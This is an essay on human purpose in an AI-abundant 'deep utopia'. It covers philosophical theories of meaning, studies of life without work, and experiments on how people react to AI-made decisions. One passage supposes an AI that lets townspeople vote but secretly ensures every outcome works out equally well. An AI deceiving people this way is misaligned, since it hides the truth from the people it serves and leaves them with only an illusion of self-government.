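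Bostrom's response to deep redundancy starts with pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, but advanced technology could provide far greater pleasure without the squalor. He then adds "experience texture", meaning that people would take pleasure in something worth contemplating, such as a beautiful landscape or a mathematical truth.

So far in Bostrom's account, people only receive experiences. To give them something to do, he adds artificial purpose, which golfers already have. A golfer has no practical need to get a ball into 18 holes, and could do it faster by carrying the ball. She makes using a club part of the goal, and in deep utopia she would also have to rule out asking an AI to get the ball in for her.

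Some people would want purposes they hadn't invented, and Bostrom thinks other people could provide these. Suppose a man wants his sister to be happy, and she wants him to sing at her wedding. A robot with a better voice would not satisfy her wish, so he has to practise. Traditions can work similarly, since a congregation that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping up its tradition.

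Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of these solutions gimmicky. For example, one person could arrange to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend an urgent reason to climb. The sister's wish for her brother to sing at the wedding is less contrived, because she would have wanted it even if he had plenty to do. Friends who invented wishes to keep one another busy might soon see through the arrangement.

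Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", which he compares to stars that daylight hides. While there is hunger to relieve, few people think much about honouring a great-grandmother or about the shape of their life as a whole. These values might deserve more attention once the urgent problems were gone.

### Whether meaning requires making a difference

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory is stricter. According to Hammerton, it requires a meaningful life to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. A nurse who cares about her patients and helps them recover meets this condition, but a man who only admires nurses does not. Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this condition if human effort were entirely redundant.

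He asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good. People in deep utopia would have more good things to appreciate and more time to appreciate them. Few people would say that a bedridden woman who loves music and her family has a meaningless life, which supports his case. Metz could answer that her affection makes her family's lives better, so she does produce something of value.

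Bostrom's own theory is called "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". It requires a purpose that takes in much of a person's life and comes from beyond her everyday concerns. She doesn't have to produce anything good, so a life of religious devotion could qualify. Hammerton considers the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals.

Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for lost meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Different methods of weighing them can favor different lives. Suppose an ordinary life today scores 5 for enjoyment and 5 for meaning, while a life in deep utopia scores 20 for enjoyment and 1 for meaning. Adding the scores favors utopia, 21 to 10. But someone who thinks enjoyment is worth little without meaning might multiply them, which favors today's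 life, 25 to 20. The scores are invented, but however much detail Bostrom gave about utopian pleasures, a reader still wouldn't know whether to add or multiply.

### A life of games

Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in utopia would do nothing but play games. He imagined machines that supplied every material want, and people who had no psychological troubles and no scientific questions left to answer. Someone who still chose to build a house by hand, when a machine could supply one, would be taking on an unnecessary difficulty for its own sake, which Suits counted as playing a game.

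Suits's definition of a game has four parts. A game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. Players may use only certain means to reach it. The rules exclude more efficient means, such as a helicopter, and players accept the rules because the activity would be impossible without them. He shortened this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian (2026) quotes his observation that adding such obstacles would be irrational in anything except a game.

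The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that Suits's utopia is unintelligible because nobody has a clear sense of what its games would be like. John Danaher points out an ambiguity on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), since Suits's definition seems to turn everything people do in utopia into a game. That would include carpentry and mountaineering, which are easy to imagine. Yorke's objection is more convincing when applied to the marvellous new games that would have to keep people interested for centuries.

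Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that a weightlifting contest might lose its excitement if a computer could predict exactly how much a competitor would lift after a year's training. Team games would be harder to predict, and players could agree not to look at the forecast, as people doing a crossword agree not to look up the answers. Chess has remained popular in the decades since computers overtook the best human players.

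In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) develops Suits's idea into a proposal. He thinks that paid work is bad for most people and that they should welcome its automation, but that automation elsewhere could block human achievement and turn people into "moral patients", who receive well-being but do not bring about change. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, but the Dublin Review of Books reports that he rejects this option because it would make people too dependent on technology and still commit them to a life of work. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people withdraw into game-like worlds.

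Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial. Winning does not cure a disease or add to human knowledge, and the players know this, but their skills, friendships and disappointments are real. He thinks a life of games would suit craftspeople especially well. A furniture maker who has to sell tables may rush a joint she would like to get right, but without customers she could take as long as she wanted. On IEET, Danaher also draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that achieving something difficult can be good in itself even when the goal is worthless.

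### Feeling useful and being useful

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, helps show what these theories share and where they differ. Someone floats in a tank while electrodes give her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel, and she believes they are really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in the tank because they want to do things, such as saving a village from a flood, and not just have the experience of doing them.

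People may refuse to enter an experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in one, and close to half of those told nothing about their life outside chose to stay. But someone who prefers a pleasant illusion can still recognise that nobody in it needs her.

Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which would produce whatever result a person would have produced. This time the village is real and the machine saves it. He found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. A well-meaning superintelligence is close to a result machine, because it would give the woman everything she wanted for the village but leave her no chance to save it herself.

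A golfer's position differs from either woman's. She really hits the ball, and she knows that nobody needs her to. The objection to the experience machine doesn't apply to Suits's games, because the activity is real, but the games still wouldn't satisfy someone who wants other people to need her.

### A wetland restored by hand

Suppose Grace lives beside a marsh that farmers drained a century ago. An AI offers to restore it overnight. She asks the AI to wait, and spends ten years blocking ditches, clearing scrub and planting reeds. In the tenth spring, forty pairs of lapwings nest there.

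| Theory | What is valuable in Grace's work | What she would lose if the AI did it overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on pleasure | Her enjoyment | Nothing that other pleasures couldn't replace |
| Bostrom on rich experience | Seeing and understanding the marsh as it changes | Some of that understanding, though she could watch lapwings nine years sooner |
| Bostrom on artificial purpose | Pursuing a goal under limits she has set | The activity, until she sets another goal |
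| Bostrom on meaning | Her devotion to something larger than herself | Little, since she could love the AI's marsh too |
| Suits | Overcoming obstacles she could have avoided | This game, though she could choose another |
| Danaher | Her skill and care | A chance to practise this craft |
| Metz | The good she does for the birds and her neighbours | Her part in producing it |
| Nozick | Really having done it | Having done it |

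Suits would call this a game if Grace uses a spade because she wants the challenge. If she uses it because she believes that a marsh restored by hand is a better marsh, it isn't a game by his definition, though she may be wrong about the marsh.

Metz's theory may be more favorable to Grace than it first appears. A lifeguard who pulls a swimmer out of the sea has saved him, even if a second lifeguard was standing ready. Similarly, Grace produces the marsh, even though the AI would have produced it if she hadn't. Deep redundancy makes her effort unnecessary, but it doesn't follow that it achieves nothing.

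However, Grace is slower than the AI that could do the work for her. If the AI's marsh would have attracted forty pairs every spring, 360 nestings were lost over the nine springs when hers had no lapwings. Danaher argues that if self-driving cars are safer, people who insist on driving do wrong to those they endanger, and that people could be obliged to leave many other tasks to machines for the same reason. Grace has a strong reason to accept the AI's offer if she mainly wants to help the lapwings, but she can refuse if she is working mainly for herself.

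A woman restoring a marsh for lapwings could let the AI do most of the work and keep one corner for herself. That would do the birds little harm, but she would have less to be proud of. The compromise would be much harder to defend in a hospital, where a doctor who kept a few patients for her own fulfilment would be risking their lives.

### What Bostrom sets aside

Some of Grace's neighbours might prefer a football pitch to her marsh, and none of these theories explains how the town should decide between them. Critics could object that Bostrom, Suits and Danaher treat purpose as a private matter, as if each person only had to find a satisfying way to spend the day.

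The objection is partly unfair to Bostrom. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* notes that much of *Deep Utopia* is about how social interaction could provide purpose. A man who sings at his sister's wedding is not pursuing a private hobby, although singing there gives him no say in how his society is run.

Bostrom discusses some political questions, but Astral Codex Ten observes that he "barely touches" politics as a source of meaning. Smith reports Bostrom's argument that, because land is finite, population growth would eventually use up the abundance unless countries controlled it together. In his conversation with Bi, Bostrom lists politicians, along with priests and prostitutes, among the workers people may want to be human even if a machine could do the job equally well.

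He told Clearer Thinking that the book "brackets" three problems: making AI do what people intend, governing its use, and treating digital minds ethically. He wanted to ask what would happen after people had solved them. That is a reasonable way to isolate a philosophical question. He also hopes the book will help any group that has to choose humanity's future to think more generously. In this picture, people make the great collective choice before utopia and then enjoy the result.

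But in the same interview, Bostrom describes governance as a continuous effort by many people to make the world more benevolent and cooperative, rather than a puzzle with a clever answer. If he is right, that effort would continue after utopia began. By setting governance aside as an obstacle on the way to utopia, he also sets aside one of the few serious tasks that might remain. The economist Robin Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, doubts that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control of such a world for long. Keeping it that way would presumably take some effort, though the AI might do that work too.

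Danaher comes closer to treating politics as a purpose. He borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's distinction between labour, which keeps people alive; work, which builds lasting things; and action, in which people do something new among others. Arendt valued action most. Danaher suggests that people freed from jobs could spend more time on politics, somewhat like the leisured classes of Greece and Rome, though he doesn't rely much on this argument.

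It also fits badly with the rest of his proposal. He wants people to retreat from pursuing objective goods, including reducing inequality and suffering, and leave these largely to machines, but much of politics is about these goods. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* reports that Danaher expects his virtual utopia to secure human agency. It might secure individual agency, since people could choose their games, but they would have little collective agency if machines decided everything outside the games.

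### Governing together as a purpose

An AI could write a better plan for Grace's town than the residents would, but if it decided for them, the decision would not be theirs. Like the wedding song and the religious ritual, self-government is something people can have only by doing it themselves. Its value here lies in the activity. Donahue makes a separate claim, that a people should have the chance to build a record of moral achievement, although a town might get both from the same vote.

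This argument proves less than it seems to. If an AI completes a crossword for someone, she hasn't completed it herself, but that is no reason to build a society around crosswords. Governing has to be valuable for some reason besides the fact that other agents can't do it on people's behalf.

Politics does offer more than a game when the decision binds people who disagree. If Grace abandons a crossword, only she is affected. If the town votes for the football pitch, she and the lapwings lose their marsh, whether or not she enjoys politics. Her neighbours also have a reason to listen to her that they would not have if she were playing a game. And if a marsh and a pitch are both reasonable uses of the land, the AI has no correct answer to give them, so their arguments are more than a slow way to reach an answer it already has.

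Abundance would also create new disputes. Bostrom mentions zones where people could suspend utopia and, for example, climb a mountain with no hope of rescue. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and begs to be saved, and whether the law should allow such zones. A society with brain editing would have to decide whether parents may use it on their children.

So the AI would not need to invent political problems to keep people occupied. It might be tempted to, because real decisions can go wrong. Suppose it let residents debate and vote on the marsh, but secretly made sure every outcome worked out equally well. They would be like students at a model United Nations, who argue over sanctions that no country will face. The students may learn a lot and make lifelong friends, and Danaher would rightly say that those benefits are real. But the students know they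 aren't governing anyone. If the residents didn't know this about themselves, they would experience self-government without having it, much like someone in Nozick's tank.

Suits imagined what might happen if people in his utopia couldn't bear to think of their lives as games. They would persuade themselves that hand-built houses were better than machine-made ones and that scientists had to solve old problems again. Eventually they would ban the computers, and their games would come to seem vital to survival. A town's residents could protect their purpose in the same way by banning the AI's advice and then telling themselves that their mistakes were unavoidable. Their decisions would have real stakes again, but they would suffer needless harm and take comfort in a false belief.

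Decisions with real stakes can also have terrible results. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene, a city that had rebelled. The assembly reversed its decision the next day, and a ship carrying the new order arrived just in time to stop the massacre. The second vote mattered because the first would have been carried out. But the Mytileneans had no vote in either, and nobody should have to risk their life so that other people can have a meaningful debate. An AI could forbid massacres and still let residents make mistakes they would have to live with themselves, such as building a sports pitch that floods every winter.

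People could still give up this purpose, even though machines could not take it from them. If every resident asked a personal AI how to vote and followed its advice, they would vote without making the decision themselves. They could instead use the AI to find out whether the pitch would flood, and decide for themselves whether football was worth the loss of the lapwings. That would take effort, and many people would rather spend their time on something else, such as golf. Bostrom told Bi he finds it a little funny when philosophers conclude that the best human life is a philosopher's. People who love meetings may have a similar bias towards politics.

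Politics couldn't fill much of everyone's time either. If 10,000 residents each spoke for five minutes about the marsh, the debate would last 833 hours, or eight years at two hours a week. If they instead met in groups of fifty, each person could speak for more than two minutes every week. But a group of fifty might have authority only over its own street, so residents would have more say over benches and trees than over whether parents may edit their children's brains.

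## How people live when they do not need to work

People who already live without a job, or without needing all of their wages, provide some evidence of whether people freed from work would go to meetings, play golf or do neither. The most thorough study of a whole community without work was of an Austrian village that was also desperately poor. Lottery winners, people on a basic income and pensioners have more money, but most of them live among people who still go to work.

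### The village of Marienthal

The textile factory in Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, closed in 1929. Austrian socialists were then arguing about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. The Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to settle the question, according to Marcus in *Austria*. Researchers worked there from November 1931 to May 1932. Unemployment then affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. The researchers did not want to arrive as reporters, so they handed out clothes and ran a sewing class while taking notes, as Lazarsfeld (1932) explains in *An unemployed village*.

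*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) reports apathy among the unemployed. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging and had just acquired more books. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and a German nationalist athletic club lost half, although both had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. The party's serious newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers, while a lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27%, although it cost the unemployed more than twice as much.

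Some of these losses have other causes. The membership figures start two years before the factory closed, and some residents moved away. The glee club lost 62% of its members largely because the office staff who sang in it left the village. But cost can't explain why people stopped borrowing free books. Organisations with a practical use did better, and the cremation society, which spared families a sudden funeral bill, grew by 19%.

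Election turnout stayed between 92% and 94% because Austrian law required people to vote, so the turnout figures did not reflect that people had stopped reading and arguing about politics.

The men also lost track of time. Of a hundred men, 88 were not wearing a watch. About two-thirds of the men the researchers watched walking along the main street stopped at least twice. One man, asked to account for his day hour by hour, wrote for the late morning, "In the meantime midday comes around." The village park, once a source of pride, became overgrown, though almost everyone had time to weed it.

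The women's days were still full, because they cooked, mended and looked after the children on very little money. But many wanted to go back to the factory, where they had worked eight hours a day before starting the housework. A 29-year-old said it was "not only for the money" and that a woman alone at home wasn't really alive.

### What a job supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the book, later developed a theory of what the villagers had lost. She argued that besides paying wages, a job gives the day a structure, brings people into contact with others outside their family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a status and keeps them active. People can find each of these elsewhere, but they have to arrange it themselves, while a job imposes all five even on someone who dislikes it. The theory fits the women of Marienthal well. Housework kept them busy and structured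 their days, but they said they missed company and a wider life.

The Marienthal study can't separate the harm of losing work from the harm of losing money. Household incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages, and one boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Lazarsfeld classed residents by attitude: 14% were unbroken, with an average income of 34 schillings a month; 47% were resigned, with 30; and 39% were broken, with 23. Their energy may have helped the unbroken earn a little more, but Lazarsfeld also expected more people to break down as their relief payments shrank. If the residents had still received full pay, they might have kept using the library.

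### Swedish lottery winners

Lotteries give people money at random and leave them their jobs, so they show the effect of money separately from the effect of losing work. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied 200,937 Swedish players, comparing people who had the same chance of a large prize but won different amounts. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. The drop began at once and lasted more than ten years. Winners mostly worked somewhat shorter hours, and they were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation. They also earned less from self-employment, so the money doesn't seem to have led many of them to start businesses.

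A million kronor was about six years' disposable income for a typical Swede in 2000, so few winners under fifty could have stopped work for good. The study is good evidence of how people use some extra freedom, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they never needed wages again.

For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 lottery players five to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain was small but showed no sign of fading, and it arose largely because winners felt better about their finances. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller and could have been zero. Unlike the men of Marienthal, these winners did not decline psychologically, but they kept their jobs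 and so kept most of what Jahoda thought a job provides.

### Trials of a basic income

A post-scarcity society would probably pay people regularly, unlike a lottery, which pays winners all at once. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, ran the largest American trial of regular payments. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes averaging about $29,900. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years and gave the rest $50 a month.

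The January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the larger payments reduced work by one to two hours a week and the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The trial ruled out even small increases in childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients also kept time diaries on a phone app, and an earlier version of the paper by Vivalt and colleagues reports no clear change in how long they spent with friends, children or anyone else. The closest result to a clear change was a decrease in time spent with their boss. Recipients' well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the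 comparison group.

A German trial had better results. From June 2021 to May 2024, the Berlin charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month, while researchers also followed a much larger group who received nothing. Both groups kept working about 40 hours a week on average, and the recipients reported better mental health and more satisfaction with their lives. The German recipients lived alone and already had incomes, whereas many of the Americans were poor and had children. The German trial was also so small that it could have missed a fall of an hour or two a week in working time, so the two trials' results on work may not conflict.

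Results from other American trials vary. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 pilots since 2017, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But the pilots paid about $12,000 per person on average, a third of what OpenResearch paid over three years, and people have less reason to give up a job for a smaller sum.

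All these payments were temporary, so a recipient who left her job would soon need another, and an employer might ask about the gap. People with a permanent income might cut their working hours much further. They might also make longer commitments, such as a seven-year apprenticeship in violin-making, which is hard to justify when the payments last only three years.

### Retirement

Pensioners come closer to a permanent life without work, and few people think less of them for it. But comparing them with workers of the same age is misleading, because people in poor health often retire early. Economists avoid this problem by studying what happens when people reach a pension age or when a government changes pension rules.

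Retirement seems to help some people and harm others, depending perhaps on what the job was like and what replaces it. In 2015 Peter Eibich used the ages at which Germans qualify for a state pension to estimate the effects of retirement. He found that it improved people's mental health and their own rating of their general health, and that they slept longer, exercised more and had less stress. A study of Dutch civil servants who were unexpectedly offered early retirement found that men who took it were less likely to die in the next five years. But in the United States, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found in 2018 that men's death rate rises by about 2% just after they turn 62, when they can first claim Social Security. Fitzpatrick and Moore connect the increase to leaving work and the changes in habits that follow.

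In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow unemployed people into retirement, and found that these people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had already been out of work, but now nobody expected them to look for a job. This suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what other people think one should be doing. In a society where nobody worked, people would not face that expectation.

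A 20-year-old who had never worked would also lack an advantage that pensioners have. A retired bus driver, for example, can feel that she has earned her rest and can still call herself a bus driver.

### Unearned income and voting

John Danaher suggested that people freed from jobs might give more of their time to politics. The OpenResearch trial offers little support for this idea. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the payments had no effect on political participation, and rules out an effect as large as the gap in turnout between richer and poorer Americans. It also reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, contrary to the hope that a basic income would loosen people's attachment to jobs.

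OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that almost all recipients interviewed said the money had not changed their involvement in politics. Many of those who avoided politics blamed its anger and divisiveness, which extra income does not reduce. Others said they lacked the time or energy. But recipients had gained only an hour or two a week, so the trial is weak evidence of what they would do with forty extra hours.

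Casino payments to Eastern Cherokee adults had a delayed effect. Brookings' *A story from this American Indian reservation has important lessons* describes how researchers began following children in rural North Carolina in 1993, some from Eastern Cherokee families and some not. Partway through the study, the tribe opened a casino and began paying every adult member a share of the profits, around $4,000 a year, whether or not they had jobs. The economist Randall Akee and his colleagues later matched the families to voting records.

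*Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020) reports that the money had no effect on whether the parents voted. But an earlier version of the study, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, reports that it led children from initially poorer families to vote more as adults. Money seems to have influenced voting by changing how children grew up, and a three-year trial with adults would not detect that effect.

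The casino resembles publicly owned AI on a small scale, since it belongs to the tribe and pays every adult member a dividend. However, the study looked at American elections. Turnout in elections for the tribe's own governing council would better test whether people pay attention to a source of income they own together.

It may also matter who sends the money. OpenResearch's payments came from non-profits. In Finland, the state paid a basic income to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people in 2017 and 2018. Their turnout in municipal elections rose by about three percentage points, and the effect persisted in national elections after the payments ended. OpenResearch suspects that government payments change political behaviour mainly because people credit the government for them. If so, payments from an AI company might do less to keep people voting than equal payments from a government.

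### Why the cases differ

The cases differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison isolates the effect of not working.

| Case | Income | Work | Did most people around them work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | Fell to about a quarter of wages | Lost against their will | No | Withdrawal from reading, clubs and politics |
| Swedish lottery winners | Rose, for a long time | Mostly kept | Yes | Slightly less work, slightly more satisfaction |
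| OpenResearch trial | Rose by about 40% for three years | Mostly kept | Yes | Slightly less work, a brief gain in well-being |
| German trial | Rose for three years | Kept | Yes | No clear change in work, a gain in well-being |
| Pensioners | Usually fell somewhat | Given up, often by choice | Younger people did | Mixed effects on health |

Poverty explains part of what happened in Marienthal, and stigma is probably a large part of why unemployment hurts in general. It also matters whether people choose to stop working. A lottery winner who stops working Fridays has chosen to have the day off, while the Marienthal weavers lost all their work without any say in it.

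It is harder to judge whether unemployment is easier to bear when other people are also out of work. In 2003 the economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment did less harm to people's well-being when more of those around them were also unemployed. That is encouraging for a society in which nobody has a job, but people in Marienthal withdrew even though nearly everyone there was unemployed.

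One reason may be that people with jobs had kept the village's organisations going. The local branch of the Young Socialist Workers had 37 members, only seven of them unemployed, and when one of its officers lost his job he gave up politics. Universal unemployment might therefore remove the shame of being out of work, but also the people who keep organisations running. Lazarsfeld wanted further studies of places where the unemployed lived alongside people with jobs, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

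Marienthal also showed signs of recovery. The theatre club staged four productions in 1929, when people thought they were going to starve, and ten in 1930, though its manager still complained that he had to force people to act. The wrestlers and footballers disbanded but re-formed a year later. With decent incomes and a few decades to adjust, a community might rebuild much more than Marienthal did in two years, particularly if its schools prepared children for free time as well as jobs.

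### Limits of the comparison

In all these cases, people lived in an economy that still ran on human work. When a Swedish lottery winner cut her hours as a nurse, somebody else had to cover her shifts. A pensioner who minds his grandchildren may be the reason his daughter can keep her job. Even in Marienthal there were rumours that a Czech industrialist would restart the looms. If machines did everything better, some of the activities that keep pensioners and lottery winners content might lose some of their purpose, so their contentment may overstate how well people would cope.

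Their governments also needed them, since Sweden taxed the winners' wages and Austria's parties competed for the votes of the unemployed. These studies therefore cannot show what happens to political interest when the state can ignore its citizens without losing money or labour, which Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen. The oil states are a better guide to that.

The OpenResearch, German and Finnish trials each paid no more than about 2,000 people, who lived among millions whose habits stayed the same. Recipients' friends were still at work on weekday afternoons, which made it harder to spend free time with other people. If everyone were free at once, people might form orchestras and town assemblies that a lone recipient could not, or they might do little with their time. The Cherokee children are the closest example of a generation raised on unearned income, but $4,000 a year per adult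 was far too little to live on, and they still had to find jobs when they grew up.

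## How people respond when AI decides

People ruled by an AI might not make their own decisions, unlike people who live on a pension or a basic income. To study how people react to losing or sharing control, researchers have run laboratory games, described imaginary government decisions to members of the public, and analysed what people ask chatbots to do for them.

### The price of keeping a decision

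A woman who insists on choosing her own surgeon may think she will choose well, or she may simply want the choice to be hers. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to separate these motives.

In their game, one player held the right to make a decision and could pass that right to a second player. Whoever decided chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made the project more likely to pay out. The first player had to state the minimum effort the second player would have to make for her to give up the decision. At that minimum, she should have found keeping the decision and giving it up equally attractive.

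The players later priced the two gambles that these options amounted to, with no decision right attached. Someone who cared only about money would have priced them equally. On average, the players valued the gamble from giving up the decision 16.7% more highly than the one from keeping it. For example, a player who valued the gamble from keeping the decision at 60 francs would give up the decision only for a gamble she valued at 70 francs, in effect paying ten francs to be the one who decided.

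A large majority of players valued control in this way, but a player who would pay 17% to keep a decision would still hand it to an AI that could double her winnings. The experiment helps explain why people might turn down a slightly better ruler, but gives little reason to expect them to turn down a vastly better one. Each player also had sole control of her decision, whereas a voter shares control with millions of others.

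*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment closer to politics. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to charities and other organisations on a list of ten. Normally chance decided which organisation received the money, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. They paid more when they got more influence, and they paid their taxes more honestly. However, most of them correctly expected other participants to pick organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred.

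Both findings can be true, because Bartling and her colleagues' method removed the practical benefits of control and Engel's did not. If Engel is right about taxes, many people would lose interest in voting on a budget once an AI reliably spent the money as they wished. Disagreement might revive their interest. In experiments, teams that had argued valued the right to decide highly, while teams that agreed easily put little or no value on it. Residents who agreed about a new park might be glad to let an AI plan it, but fight to keep control of a decision that divided them.

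### A budget and a wind farm

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich showed 572 people in Germany the same pie chart of how the European Union might divide its annual budget. Some read that politicians had decided on the budget, some that an AI had, and the rest that an AI had suggested it and politicians had approved it.

Participants rated how well each arrangement let citizens take part, on a scale from 1 to 5. Politicians alone scored only 1.9. Compared with them, the AI scored about half a point lower and the combination about a quarter of a point lower. Participants also considered the AI's procedure less fair and were less willing to accept its budget, even though the budgets were identical. The combination scored about as well as politicians alone on fairness and acceptance.

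Starke and Lünich had expected people to think that an AI would be better at achieving the budget's goals, such as protecting the environment. Instead, participants thought it would be worse. Some of their resistance may therefore have come from doubts about the AI's ability that a superintelligence with a good record could overcome. The participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly university-educated, so they did not represent Germans in general.

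Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, studied decisions about where to put wind turbines, which affect some neighbourhoods much more than others. In the summer of 2022 they surveyed 1,205 Germans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and education. Half read about a citizens' council that picked possible sites, and half read about an AI that picked them using data that included local opinion. In both versions, a public authority had to approve the sites.

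Participants rated the citizens' council slightly higher than the AI for giving people a say, but Lünich and colleagues found no clear difference in how fair the two procedures seemed, how well people expected them to work or how willing people were to accept the decision. This is a surprisingly good result for the AI, given that the alternative was citizens meeting to discuss the question. But participants may not have noticed much difference between the versions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated technology's role at about 3.6 for the AI and 3.2 for the council.

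Half of the participants also read a statement from a German minister that described energy as a weapon. Governments often gain extra powers in emergencies, so the statement might have made people more willing to rely on an AI. It had no clear effect, although many participants already thought of energy as a matter of national security.

Reassuring people about AI may not do much to increase their trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government projects. Their existing views of AI and of the government mattered more.

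These experiments suggest that people are much more comfortable with an AI that proposes options than with one that makes the final decision. This preference is reasonable if the officials who approve the proposals can judge them. But people could lose influence without noticing under the arrangement they seem to object to least.

### Getting the result one wanted

People may accept a decision because they like how someone made it or because they like the result. *AI-Based Decision Making*, by Esch, Fares and colleagues, examined both reasons with 329 people who were allocated topics for a university course. Some were told that a lecturer had assigned the topics, and others that an AI had, although the process was identical. How participants felt about the allocation depended on whether they got a topic they wanted, not on who had supposedly assigned it.

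*Either I win or nobody wins*, by Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo, reports a much larger experiment in Spain with a stranger result. In July 2023, 3,000 participants each chose up to three projects to fund from an imaginary regional budget of €23 million, then learned which projects had won. The decision supposedly came from a vote, a vote in which people could see one another's arguments, an AI that explained how it worked, or an AI that did not. In each group, half saw their choices win and half saw them lose.

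Getting their preferred projects affected people's satisfaction far more than the procedure did. But people whose projects lost were most satisfied when an AI decided without giving an explanation. They were less satisfied with both kinds of vote, and with the AI that explained that it took everyone's votes into account.

Losing a vote may be unpleasant because it shows that other people wanted something else. A woman who wanted a swimming pool can resent the neighbours who voted for a car park, but she has nobody to resent if an AI simply announces that the car park is best. If so, explanations could make people less content, which would be a problem for philosophers who think a legitimate ruler must explain itself. But the budget was imaginary, and someone who had to live beside a real car park might ask how the AI had reached its decision.

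People may also feel differently about an AI before and after it decides. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of Portsmouth and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. Most participants preferred an algorithm to a person for deciding how to share out money, but they were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with a person's and thought them less fair. People who vote to put an AI in charge might therefore later regret that choice even if the AI governs as promised.

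Language models can differ from people and from one another in their moral judgments, though one reason to prefer an AI is the belief that it has no views of its own. To test this belief, Engel and his colleagues gave four models several moral dilemmas in which saving five people means killing one. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley. Claude was very reluctant to push a man off a bridge or sacrifice a patient, but the other three were quite willing. A hospital that replaced its ethics committee with one of these models would therefore still be choosing which moral views to follow.

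### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also help people reach their own decision. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, drafts statements that all members of a divided group might endorse. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals.

Suppose five people disagree about whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each writes a short opinion. One language model uses these opinions to draft several possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to find the most promising drafts. The five people judge and criticize these, the system revises them, and the people choose among the new versions. A man who opposes the change might find that the revised statement now includes his worry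 about pressure from teachers.

The trials involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views tended to converge during the process, and successful statements included the minority's objections while reflecting the majority's view. Tessler and colleagues found much the same in an online citizens' assembly designed to resemble the British population.

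These results are encouraging but modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, yet they won 44% of the comparisons. The participants wrote to the machine instead of talking to one another, so they had no chance to become friends or change an opponent's mind directly.

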